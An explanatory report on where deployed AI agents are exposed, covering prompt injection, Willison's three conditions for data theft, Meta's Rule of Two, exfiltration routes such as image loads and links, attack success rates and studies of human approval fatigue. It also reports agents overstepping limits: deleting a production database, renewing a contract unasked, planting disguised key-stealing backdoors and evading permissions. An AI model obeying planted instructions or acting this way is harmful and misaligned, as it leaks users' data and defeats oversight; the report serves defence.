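# Where deployed AI agents are most exposed: tools, sensitive data and real-world actions

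## What agents are connected to, and why combinations matter

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching a mailbox or calling another company's service. A chatbot without tools produces text that a person decides how to use, whereas an agent can delete a file, send a message, publish a software release or pay a bill before anyone reviews its reasoning. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests, answer employees' questions from internal documents and carry out transactions with other firms' systems.

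Some agents do damage by misjudging a task. Others follow an instruction that an outsider hid in text they read, using all the access their owner gave them. In both cases, the harm depends heavily on what the agent can reach. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, a planted instruction achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions in a closed environment, but the same instruction could cause a data leak or unauthorised changes to company systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

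### How an agent works

An agent starts work when a person gives it an instruction or when an event, such as a new email, a form entry or a bug report, triggers it automatically. It then runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. It combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. In Bolin's example, the user asks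 for a diagram in a project's introductory file. The model first returns a tool call to print that file, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the next prompt.

The model can act on a file or a bank account only by writing a request that ordinary software carries out, so a company can build hard limits into that software. But whatever a tool returns becomes input to later steps. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and a sentence from a web page it opened at the start may still be in the prompt an hour later, when the model picks the next command to run.

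A harness alone does not fully restrict an agent. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits access to files and the network. Those limits do not apply to tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard services use to offer tools to agents, so each service must enforce its own guardrails.

### Four deployment patterns

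Most business agents fit one of four deployment patterns, though one product can fit two of them. An API, mentioned in the last row, is the interface one program uses to call another.

| Pattern | Everyday example | Who or what starts it | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-executing developer agent | Fixing a bug in a company's private code | Usually a developer, sometimes a new bug report | Source code, documentation, test results, web pages | Files, installed packages, proposed or published code |
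| Workflow automation | Sorting a customer complaint and drafting a reply | A trigger, such as the complaint's arrival | The complaint and the customer's record | Records, tickets, outgoing messages |
| Internal assistant (copilot) | Summarising a project before a meeting | An employee with a question | Mail, documents, chat, internal code | Often only its own answer, sometimes drafts or calendar entries |
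| API-driven agent | Checking a supplier's invoice and paying it | Another program, a schedule or a person | The invoice, the purchase order, correspondence | Payments, orders and accounts at other services |

In workflow automation, a stranger may be able to start the agent, for example by sending a complaint. The sender chooses when the agent runs and what text it reads, and no employee has to be watching.

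The last column tends to understate an agent's access, because the agent's commands inherit whatever access the surrounding machine has. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this "ambient authority". In one of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent's environment happens to contain keys to other services, and every command the agent runs can use them, although nobody meant to provide them for the task. Many such keys are standing credentials, which stay valid across tasks and give whoever holds them access to a service.

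The gap is wider with a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software. An agent in a locked-down environment may have no access to live systems but still be able to start a pipeline that has permission to deploy code to them. Similarly, if an internal assistant runs under company-wide credentials, as in another of Goel's scenarios, an employee can ask it for documents that the employee has no right to open.

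### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if its user had given them. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing embarrassing or forbidden output. In the cases relevant here, the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim. The attacker is a third party whose instructions reach the agent through untrusted content, meaning text or files that an outsider could have written.

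David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection has persisted. The explanation starts with SQL injection, an older attack. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's text so that the database engine can never run the text, whatever it contains.

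A language model has no built-in partition between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. When a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV, for example, the recruiter's instruction and the CV arrive in the same sequence. If the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, nothing marks that text as data rather than an instruction.

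Developers label the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, gives each item in its prompt a role, and a developer's message should carry more weight than a user's. Some companies also train their models to rank instructions by source. These measures help, but the ranking is learned and no software enforces it, so an attacker only needs to find a phrasing for which it fails.

Attackers who have time to adapt to a defence tend to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (summarised in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human participants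 in an online contest with a $20,000 prize fund got past all 12.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Classical cases can be fixed, but there may never be a complete fix for language models, so the designer's job shifts to limiting what a confused model can do. The same article says that while an agent processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a company that would not let a stranger operate its payment system should not let an agent operate that system while reading the stranger's messages.

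### Willison's three conditions for data theft

In June 2025 Willison described a large class of attacks that require three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. If any one is missing, the attack fails. An agent that meets all three is open to exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place an outsider can read, because an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content to send the data out.

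The outside channel is the condition people most often overlook. An agent can leak data without an email tool, because any web request it makes, even one that only loads an image, can carry information to the receiving server. A link the agent shows to a user can do the same once the user clicks it. An internal assistant that looks read-only on a diagram may therefore still be able to send data out.

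Agents often get private data and untrusted content through the same tool. A mailbox holds confidential messages, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. Willison's example of a single tool that also provides a way to expose the data is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent using it could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code collections, and propose code changes that would expose the private material.

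Vendors have usually patched such flaws promptly, in most cases by blocking the route through which data could leave. That works when one company controls the whole product, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources, and no vendor sees the combination. A document search tool from one supplier and a web browser from another can each pass a security review, but a user who connects both to the same agent creates all three conditions.

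### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared on 31 October, turns this observation into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it can process untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a file, a customer record or a system setting. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same accumulated text, and a fresh prompt starts a new one. If a task needs all three properties within a session, Meta calls for at least supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

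Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, searches the user's older mail for context and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message containing a hidden instruction. When Email-Bot processes the message, it gathers private mail from the inbox and uses its sending tool to forward it to the attacker. The attack works without a software bug because the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction and the sending tool carries out the model's request.

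The designer can block this attack in several ways. Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, which keeps spam from reaching the model. It could run in a test environment with no real mail, which protects the user completely but makes an inbox assistant useless. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each option takes away something the user wanted. Restricting senders can also fail, because an attacker may take over a friend's account.

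The permitted pair can change during a session. An agent might first browse the open web without access to internal systems, then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal data but removes its ability to communicate. The web text stays in its prompt after the switch, so the rule holds only if the agent also loses the ability to alter those internal systems.

Meta's other examples include a coding agent that works across a company's internal infrastructure with few human checks. It needs to access and change live systems, so the designers keep untrusted input away from it. They filter everything that reaches the agent by who wrote it, and a person reviews material that the filter has wrongly held back. The filter's effectiveness depends on how well the company can trace authorship. For example, text from a customer's email could get through if an employee pasted it into a bug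 report, because the report carries the employee's name.

Meta's Rule of Two goes beyond Willison's three conditions by including an agent's ability to change state. Suppose Email-Bot cannot send anything anywhere but can delete messages. A hidden instruction in a spam message could make it empty the inbox. Willison's conditions do not cover this case because no data leaves. The Rule of Two does, because the bot reads untrusted input, has access to something sensitive and can change it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives an example closer to everyday work. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the codebase directs the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. This is serious even if nothing confidential leaks, because the weakened code may end up in a product that customers run.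 Willison accepted Meta's point, saying that the one problem with his earlier formulation was that it covered only data theft.

### Objections to the rule

The Rule of Two addresses planted instructions. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the threats the rule does not cover. This limitation matters most for agents like the internal coder, which complies with the rule by reading only trusted material but can still change live systems. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS with no attacker involved.

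Errors of this kind can look like reasonable steps in the agent's task. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent detects that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's permissions, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

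In a small experiment by Goel, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had five tools, including a general command line and simpler tools for reading and writing files. In one scenario, the task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the command line in 40% of runs. In another, where files contained planted instructions, it acted unsafely in 90% of runs. It acted unsafely in every run of the other two scenarios, which involved secrets stored in the environment and scripts that leaked them. Each figure comes from ten runs of one model in a setting built to expose the risk, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial products. The first scenario still shows that an agent can use a more general tool than its task needs even when no one is attacking it.

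Meta reasonably answers that the rule supplements older principles such as least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. A team therefore cannot assume that an agent is safe just because it has only two of the three properties.

People disagreed more sharply over whether an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Meta's original diagram showed the properties as overlapping circles and labelled the overlaps between pairs "safe". Willison liked the rule a lot overall, but he objected to that label for the pairing of untrusted input with the power to change state, which can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property of sensitive access covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without it can write and communicate freely, but only with systems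 that don't matter for its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule then depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts answers from a company's public account holds no secrets, so a hurried designer would count two properties. On Ayzenberg's reading, the public account is itself a sensitive system, so the agent has all three. Someone has to make that judgement for every system an agent touches. Other pairs of properties also carry risks. An assistant that reads both untrusted and private documents, but cannot send or change anything, can still give an employee a false answer, which the employee may act on. Meta classes this kind of misinformation as a lower-consequence outcome, which seems right for most questions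 but wrong for one about a supplier's bank details.

Practitioners are most troubled by the objection that useful agents need all three properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that people want agents to read their data, understand outside context and take action, and calls the resulting exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness". McKerchar adds that pilot projects fail when the restrictions leave the agent with nothing worthwhile to do. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some sought-after uses, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

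Meta's remedy for those cases is supervision, but people who see many approval requests stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some forms of human approval may create only the illusion of oversight, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings. Approval steps work far better for rare, consequential actions than for frequent, routine ones.

McKerchar recommends assuming that an attacker will at some point control the model, and containing the damage with controls outside it. For example, the agent can request an operation by name while a separate program holds the key, makes the call in a fixed format and returns only the result. Network filters can block unfamiliar destinations, and a person approves the few irreversible actions. Sophos sells the kind of security products that several of these measures rely on, but the reasoning does not depend on the vendor, and OpenAI's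 guide takes much the same position. McKerchar acknowledges that a sandboxed agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access can still leak them.

One more thorough design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted text cannot silently redirect the program's commands. According to McKerchar, no mainstream harness has adopted it. So for now, a company that wants an agent with all three properties has to accept some chance of a hijack and decide how much a hijacked agent could do.

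### What an agent can reach and what it can finish

OpenAI's August 2026 guide offers three measures for that decision. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent, including the records and systems it can get into, what it can do there and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm the agent can still do despite all enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another independent decision is required.

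An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface, because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. If a person must approve every message, the agent cannot send one on its own. But it can still read the records, and if it can also open web pages, customer data may leak that way without any message being sent. A reviewer who looked only at the email tool would greatly underestimate the blast radius.

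Much of what companies count as protection is not "enforced" under the definition. A prompt instruction not to contact strangers is guidance, and so is a second model that reviews the plan and recommends caution. A network rule that blocks unapproved destinations is enforced, because it holds whatever the model outputs. OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the effect they restrict, with payment thresholds in the payment system and merge rules in the code repository.

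These measures add detail to the Rule of Two, which sorts agents by whether they have each of three properties. Two agents can have all three and still differ greatly in what they can complete on their own. One may be able to save a draft, and another to move money. But a limit on the size of each payment does not limit how many payments an agent makes, and an attacker has thousands of chances to exploit an agent that handles thousands of items.

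### Why repetition matters

Suppose each exposure to a planted instruction succeeds with chance p. The chance that one exposure fails is 1−p. If the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the odds of the next, the chance that all n of them fail is (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n.

A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 (p = 1%) has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 attacks (n = 200), since 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

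*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides realistic values of p. It reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. At those rates, the formula gives the following chances of at least one success.

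| Chance per exposure | 10 exposures | 50 exposures | 200 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An exposure here is an encounter with a hostile text, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. If an email agent processes 200 messages a day and one in a thousand carries an attack, it will take almost three years to reach 200 exposures. An attacker can cause as many in an afternoon by sending 200 messages. Nobody has a good figure for how common attacks are in ordinary content. McKerchar notes that the best-known cases are still researchers' demonstrations. He also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in the previous November.

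The independence assumption is false in practice, and the error can be large. Suppose one agent in a hundred always obeys a certain attack and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, as before, but a randomly chosen agent's chance of being hijacked after 200 exposures is still 1%, because repeating the attack doesn't make it work on an agent that resists it. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and the formula.

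VentureBeat reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation. On a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% within 24 tries. The measured figure after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, so repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than independence would predict. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, which suggests that the success rate of a single attempt depends on the whole deployment and not only on the model.

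Dependence also affects how to read a long list of successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that such a list may contain the same attack many times. Some strategies found in the competition worked on 21 of its 41 target behaviours and across several model families. A company that runs fifty agents on one model may therefore not have fifty independent chances of resisting, because an attack that defeats one agent may defeat most of them in the same week. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so p can rise as n grows.

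Models are getting harder to hijack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports the company's most robust result to that date on an outside benchmark of these attacks. The problem remains open, and developers still pay people to look for failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against the harnesses that companies use. In the simple formula, reducing the chance of a hijack per exposure from 1% to 0.1% cuts the chance over 200 exposures from 87% to 18%, but over 2,000 exposures the chance is 86% even at the lower rate.

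## What deployed agents can reach: the measurements

A company can list the tools it has given its own agents, but nobody knows the full range of what agents across the economy can reach. Three studies from 2026 each measure part of it. Anthropic counted individual tool calls, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute counted the tools that developers publish for agents, and a group from UC Berkeley, IBM and other institutions surveyed people who build agents for businesses. Some of their figures seem to conflict. For example, fewer than one tool call in a hundred appears to be irreversible, yet tools that change something outside the conversation make up about two-thirds of tool downloads.

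### A sample of almost a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot link separate calls into sessions, so it had to judge each call on its own. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, whose sessions it can follow from start to finish.

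For privacy reasons, nobody at Anthropic read the customers' calls. Claude classified each one from its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. The main results were:

- nearly 50% of calls were for software engineering;
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step;
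- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

In a sample of this size, the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000, and the 27% with no apparent human involvement come to about 270,000. These totals are separate, so they do not show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved. Software had by far the largest share. Cosmic, a software company that transcribed Anthropic's chart, lists back-office automation next at 9.1%, followed by marketing (4.4%), sales (4.3%) and finance (4.0%).

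Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications, "no human" was nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates users' messages has text from people in its context, although none of them is directing it. The figures could also miss some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work afterwards in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

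Claude also scored each call for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. In the group with the highest average score (6.0), agents planted backdoors to steal API keys and disguised the backdoors as ordinary development work. Anthropic suspects that many of these calls were security tests, which its data cannot distinguish from real use. Groups with somewhat lower scores look more like everyday business, such as retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and deploying fixes to live web applications (3.6).

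Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. This matters for security because a long task usually gives an agent more chances to read something hostile or make a mistake, and a person is less likely to be involved in those tasks.

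Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have replaced step-by-step approval with active monitoring, and argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action.

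That is a fair reading for work that goes wrong slowly, such as a bad redesign of a program, because a user who is watching can stop it halfway. It is less reassuring for a single command that deletes a database, because the command has finished by the time the user sees it.

### What a count of irreversible calls leaves out

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which has an obvious outside effect. Reading a medical record leaves the record unchanged, so a classifier that checks whether actions can be undone would be unlikely to flag it. But if the agent then shows the record to the wrong person, that disclosure can't be undone. A disclosure may also look like an ordinary page fetch in a list of tool calls, if the agent puts customer data into the address of a web page it requests.

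So the 0.8% is best understood as the share of calls that visibly could not be undone. The share that could do lasting harm is probably larger, though the data do not show by how much.

Judging calls one at a time can also miss risks that arise from a combination of calls. Suppose an agent opens a supplier's web page, looks up a customer in an internal database and then requests another web page. Each call only reads data and would probably get a low risk score, but together they meet Willison's three conditions for data theft. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reconstruct how individual actions combine into longer sequences.

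The rate is a share of calls, so it doesn't measure how many tasks include an irreversible step. A rate of 0.8% is one call in 125. If every task took 125 calls and ended with an irreversible one, the rate would be 0.8%, yet every task would include an action that can't be undone. The rate could be the same if a few agents made all the irreversible calls and most tasks contained none. Agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly, also make up more of the sample than agents that finish quickly. A support agent that reads a complaint and sends a reply adds only two calls to the sample, one of them irreversible.

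Another problem with using ordinary traffic to estimate exposure to attack is that a hijacked agent does not make its usual mix of calls. If it normally uses a tool for sending files to outsiders once in a thousand calls, the attacker still needs only one such call. Ordinary traffic is a good guide to an agent's everyday mistakes, but not to the harm from a hijack, which depends on everything the agent is able to do.

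Anthropic's own security reviewers look at whole deployments, and they ask questions that can't be answered from a single tool call. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for corporate security chiefs, the questions for each proposed use include what untrusted content the agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, and how much damage could result if something goes wrong.

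### The tools that developers publish and install

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined the tools themselves. Stein collected 177,436 of them from 19,388 public MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer one or more tools to agents through MCP. The collection runs from November 2024, when the protocol appeared, to February 2026. A language model then sorted every tool by its direct effect:

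- a perception tool reads data, for example by searching for event tickets;
- a reasoning tool analyses data or ideas, for example by working through a biomedical research question;
- an action tool changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

Stein also separated narrow-purpose tools from general-purpose ones. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment. A tool that can only transfer cryptocurrency is narrow, even though a transfer may have serious consequences. A general-purpose tool gives the agent an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a command line that runs any code. A company can judge a narrow tool largely from its description and put a limit on it. But an agent can use the same browser to download a file it needs or a piece of malware, so approving the browser does little to control what the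 agent does with it, and someone has to review each use.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers that mainly offer such tools received 90% of downloads. Stein measured use by downloads and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Developers have published more tools that read (51%) than act (36%), but the action tools are on the servers people install. The shift was larger among servers from registered companies, where the action share rose from 21% to 71%.

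General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of the general-purpose servers downloaded, 94% could take actions, whereas 95% of the downloaded perception tools were narrow. Stein infers that agents are taking potentially consequential actions in the least controlled environments, where they operate browsers and whole computers instead of restricted interfaces that a service has built for them.

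Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as systems administration, with finance as the main exception. Agents had about 36 times as many public tools available in February 2026 as in January 2025, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. The share of new servers with signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% to 62% in the same period, so the number of tools now depends less on how many people have time to build them.

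Stein estimated use from download figures, which were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with ten action tools and two reading tools therefore adds ten actions and two reads to the count, even if the agent only ever reads. Downloads also exclude tools that run on a remote server and the ready-made connectors in commercial chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies run every day.

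The classifications also vary in reliability. Human checkers agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, but only 72% of the time on whether it was narrow or general purpose. The large rise in action tools would remain even if many tools were misclassified. The rise in general-purpose tools, from 41% to 50%, is small, so it deserves more caution.

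A tool classed as "perception" can still be unsafe. Stein's classes work well for describing what a tool changes, but a tool can leak data without changing anything. A web search, for example, is a perception tool, yet its query can carry private data to an outside company.

### What business systems handle

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 52% mainly served a company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Humans intervened after at most 10 steps in 68% of the systems and after fewer than five in 47%. Confidential or sensitive data was retrieved by 69%.

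Every survey question was optional, so these percentages do not all describe 86 systems. There were 67 answers about users, 60 about steps and about 29 about data, so the 69% represents 20 systems out of 29. Even if those 29 were a random sample of all deployed agents, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 83%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through Berkeley events, an industry meetup and their professional networks, and they set out to study successful deployments.

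The appendix gives the other kinds of data these systems handled:

| Data the system takes in | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Databases | 90% |
| Confidential or sensitive data | 69% |
| Live input from users | 66% |
| Other real-time signals | 52% |
| Persistent public data | 35% |

A system could appear in several rows. If 20 of 29 systems retrieve confidential data and 19 take live input from users, between 10 and 19 systems do both. How dangerous that combination is depends on who the users are, since an employee is usually a trusted source, while a customer typing into a support window is an outsider.

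A ten-step limit stops an agent from compounding an error for hours, but it offers less protection against attacks like the one on Meta's Email-Bot, which take only a few steps. Security depends on whether the human intervenes before the harmful step, and the survey figure doesn't measure that.

The interviews are more useful here. Six teams kept their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates service failures, writes bug reports and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. One of their agents migrates old code and tests its changes in a mirrored copy of the system. The code goes into the real system only after software has verified it. Another team put its own layer between the agent and its live systems, so the agent never touches them directly. One more team gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but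 found this hard to maintain because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

These are sensible designs, but most of them limit what an agent can change and do less to limit what it can reveal. A read-only agent can still include a confidential figure in an answer to someone who should not see it. To protect privacy, teams relied on contracts that forbid the model's provider from training on their data. These contracts cover only the provider and do not prevent an agent from leaking data to anyone else. Pan and colleagues found that teams generally prioritized output quality over security, which they link to the fact that many of the systems serve employees under human supervision.

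### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it counts | Figures on reach and control | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Calls by agents built on Claude | 0.8% irreversible, 73% with a human involved | Sequences of calls, agents built on other companies' models |
| Stein | Public MCP tools and their downloads | 65% of use is of action tools | Private tools, whether an agent calls a tool it has |
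| Pan and colleagues | Systems in production or pilot use | 69% retrieve confidential data, 68% run at most 10 steps | Most systems outside their networks, anything after November 2025 |

Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% are compatible because some actions can be reversed. For example, a programmer can normally undo an agent's edit to a file, since software projects keep earlier versions. An agent may also have an action tool installed but seldom use it. Stein's figure is closer to what agents could do, while Anthropic's is closer to what they did. Stein's is therefore more relevant to a company worried about hijacking, even though its data is cruder.

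The measurements seem to differ more sharply on software's share. Software accounts for about half of the calls in Anthropic's sample and 90% of Stein's downloads, but in the survey, technology (48%) was only slightly ahead of finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%). Respondents could name several fields for one system, which makes the figures harder to compare. But the main reason for the difference is probably that a survey counts an insurance agent and a coding agent as one system each, while the coding agent may make hundreds of calls for every few the insurance agent makes. A bank that relied on call counts could wrongly conclude that its business agents were too rare to worry about.

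Anthropic's 73% is the share of calls in which a person seems to be present, while the survey's 68% is the share of systems that stop early for a person, so the two figures are close but measure different things. Both are consistent with typical agent work being short and supervised, and a small part of it being neither. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

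None of the three studies measures how many deployed agents have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Anthropic's data covers individual calls but not the sessions they came from, Stein's covers tools but not which agents have them, and the published survey results give each property separately. For now, a company has to work out how many of its own agents have all three.

### How carefully people approve requests

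A human in the loop protects a company only if that person would refuse a bad request. The evidence on whether people would refuse is much stronger than it was in February, and it is discouraging.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they are asked about something they find worth reading.

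A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 43% of active command-line users have written rules that automatically approve any command run through a common programming language. In practice, such a rule allows nearly anything, though from the outside the agent still appears to have a permission system. Another 5% of these users have explicitly allowed every command.

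To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

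The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check had let through. Under these conditions, using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Anthropic built the check and was arguing for making it standard, so the comparison serves its interests. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and a developer with a live customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic's field data support the same conclusion as the experiment, but more weakly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

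Researchers without a product to promote found less extreme carelessness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its authority. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. When a model reviewed actions first, participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. Among participants who had written their own rules in advance, that figure was 67%. This last group ended up blocking the least overreach, although writing rules in advance might seem like a remedy for fatigue.

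Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents came from the researchers' contacts and online forums, and Salerno and colleagues point out that people tend to overstate how careful they are.

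In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This approach is sound for avoiding accidents but wrong for preventing leaks, because private data enters an agent's prompt when the agent reads it. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never let an agent access obviously sensitive data, yet 20 of the 29 business systems in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve such data. The two groups are different, but individuals may also refuse in principle what their employers' systems do routinely.

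In mid-August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same for most of its other apps. The February figures on automatic approval therefore describe a product that asked users for approval by default, which it no longer does. Because prompts are now rare, users may be more likely to read them. The check is made by a model, which can be wrong. After a round of improvements, it still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the testing company Apollo Research had devised to defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

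### Two security vendors' compilations

Two companies that sell AI security have published broader surveys of the field. These surveys cover areas that the academic studies miss, but the companies have a commercial incentive to report alarming findings.

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), from the security company Adversa, scored 100 agent products in June on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage would follow and how good their defences were. Only 11% combined wide capabilities with strong defences. The largest group, 40%, had wide capabilities and weak defences. Coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer did worst, while assistants built into office software were among the best defended.

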